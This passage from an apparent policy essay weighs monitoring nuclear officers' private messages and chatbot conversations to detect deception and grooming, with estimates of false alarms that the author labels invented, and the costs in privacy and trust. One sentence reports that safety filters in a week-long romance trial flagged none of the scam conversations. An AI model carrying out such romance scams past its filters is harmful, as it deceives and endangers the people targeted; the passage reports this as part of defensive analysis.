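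The military could go further and monitor nuclear officers' private devices. The strongest argument for doing so is that a deceived warning officer thinks his conversations are innocent and would leave them where an examiner could read them, whereas a recruited technician would buy a second phone. Monitoring private messages might therefore help most with deception and grooming, which record checks can barely detect. Officers in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) have already agreed to let officials review information about their lives off duty.

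The number of staff off duty might also be tolerable. If each of the 120 alerts a quarter led to a suspension of 13 days, which is the average time Homeland Security takes to review an alert, about 17 people would be off duty at any moment. That is far below the 10 to 15 percent of staff that nuclear units once lost to PRP's paperwork. Reading messages would add alerts. If 5,500 officers each had one chatbot conversation a day and software wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand, there would be about 2,000 false alarms a year, which would keep roughly another 70 people off duty at any moment.

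These figures are invented and based on the assumptions that reviews are prompt and that software can recognize grooming. Reviews might be slow, given the backlog at DCSA, and unresolved alerts have already kept some contractors' employees out of new posts, according to Jamison. The safety filters in the week-long romance trial flagged none of the scam conversations.

The larger harms of reading officers' private messages are harder to measure. It also exposes the messages of an officer's wife and friends, who never agreed to it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reviews research finding that even phishing tests can create friction, mistrust and fatigue among employees, and reading private messages is far more intrusive. Officers might stop writing to a chaplain or a counselor, and some might resent the service enough to listen to a stranger who shared their complaint. No one has tested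 how strong these reactions would be, but the surveys of pilots suggest that people hide things even when only a doctor is observing them.
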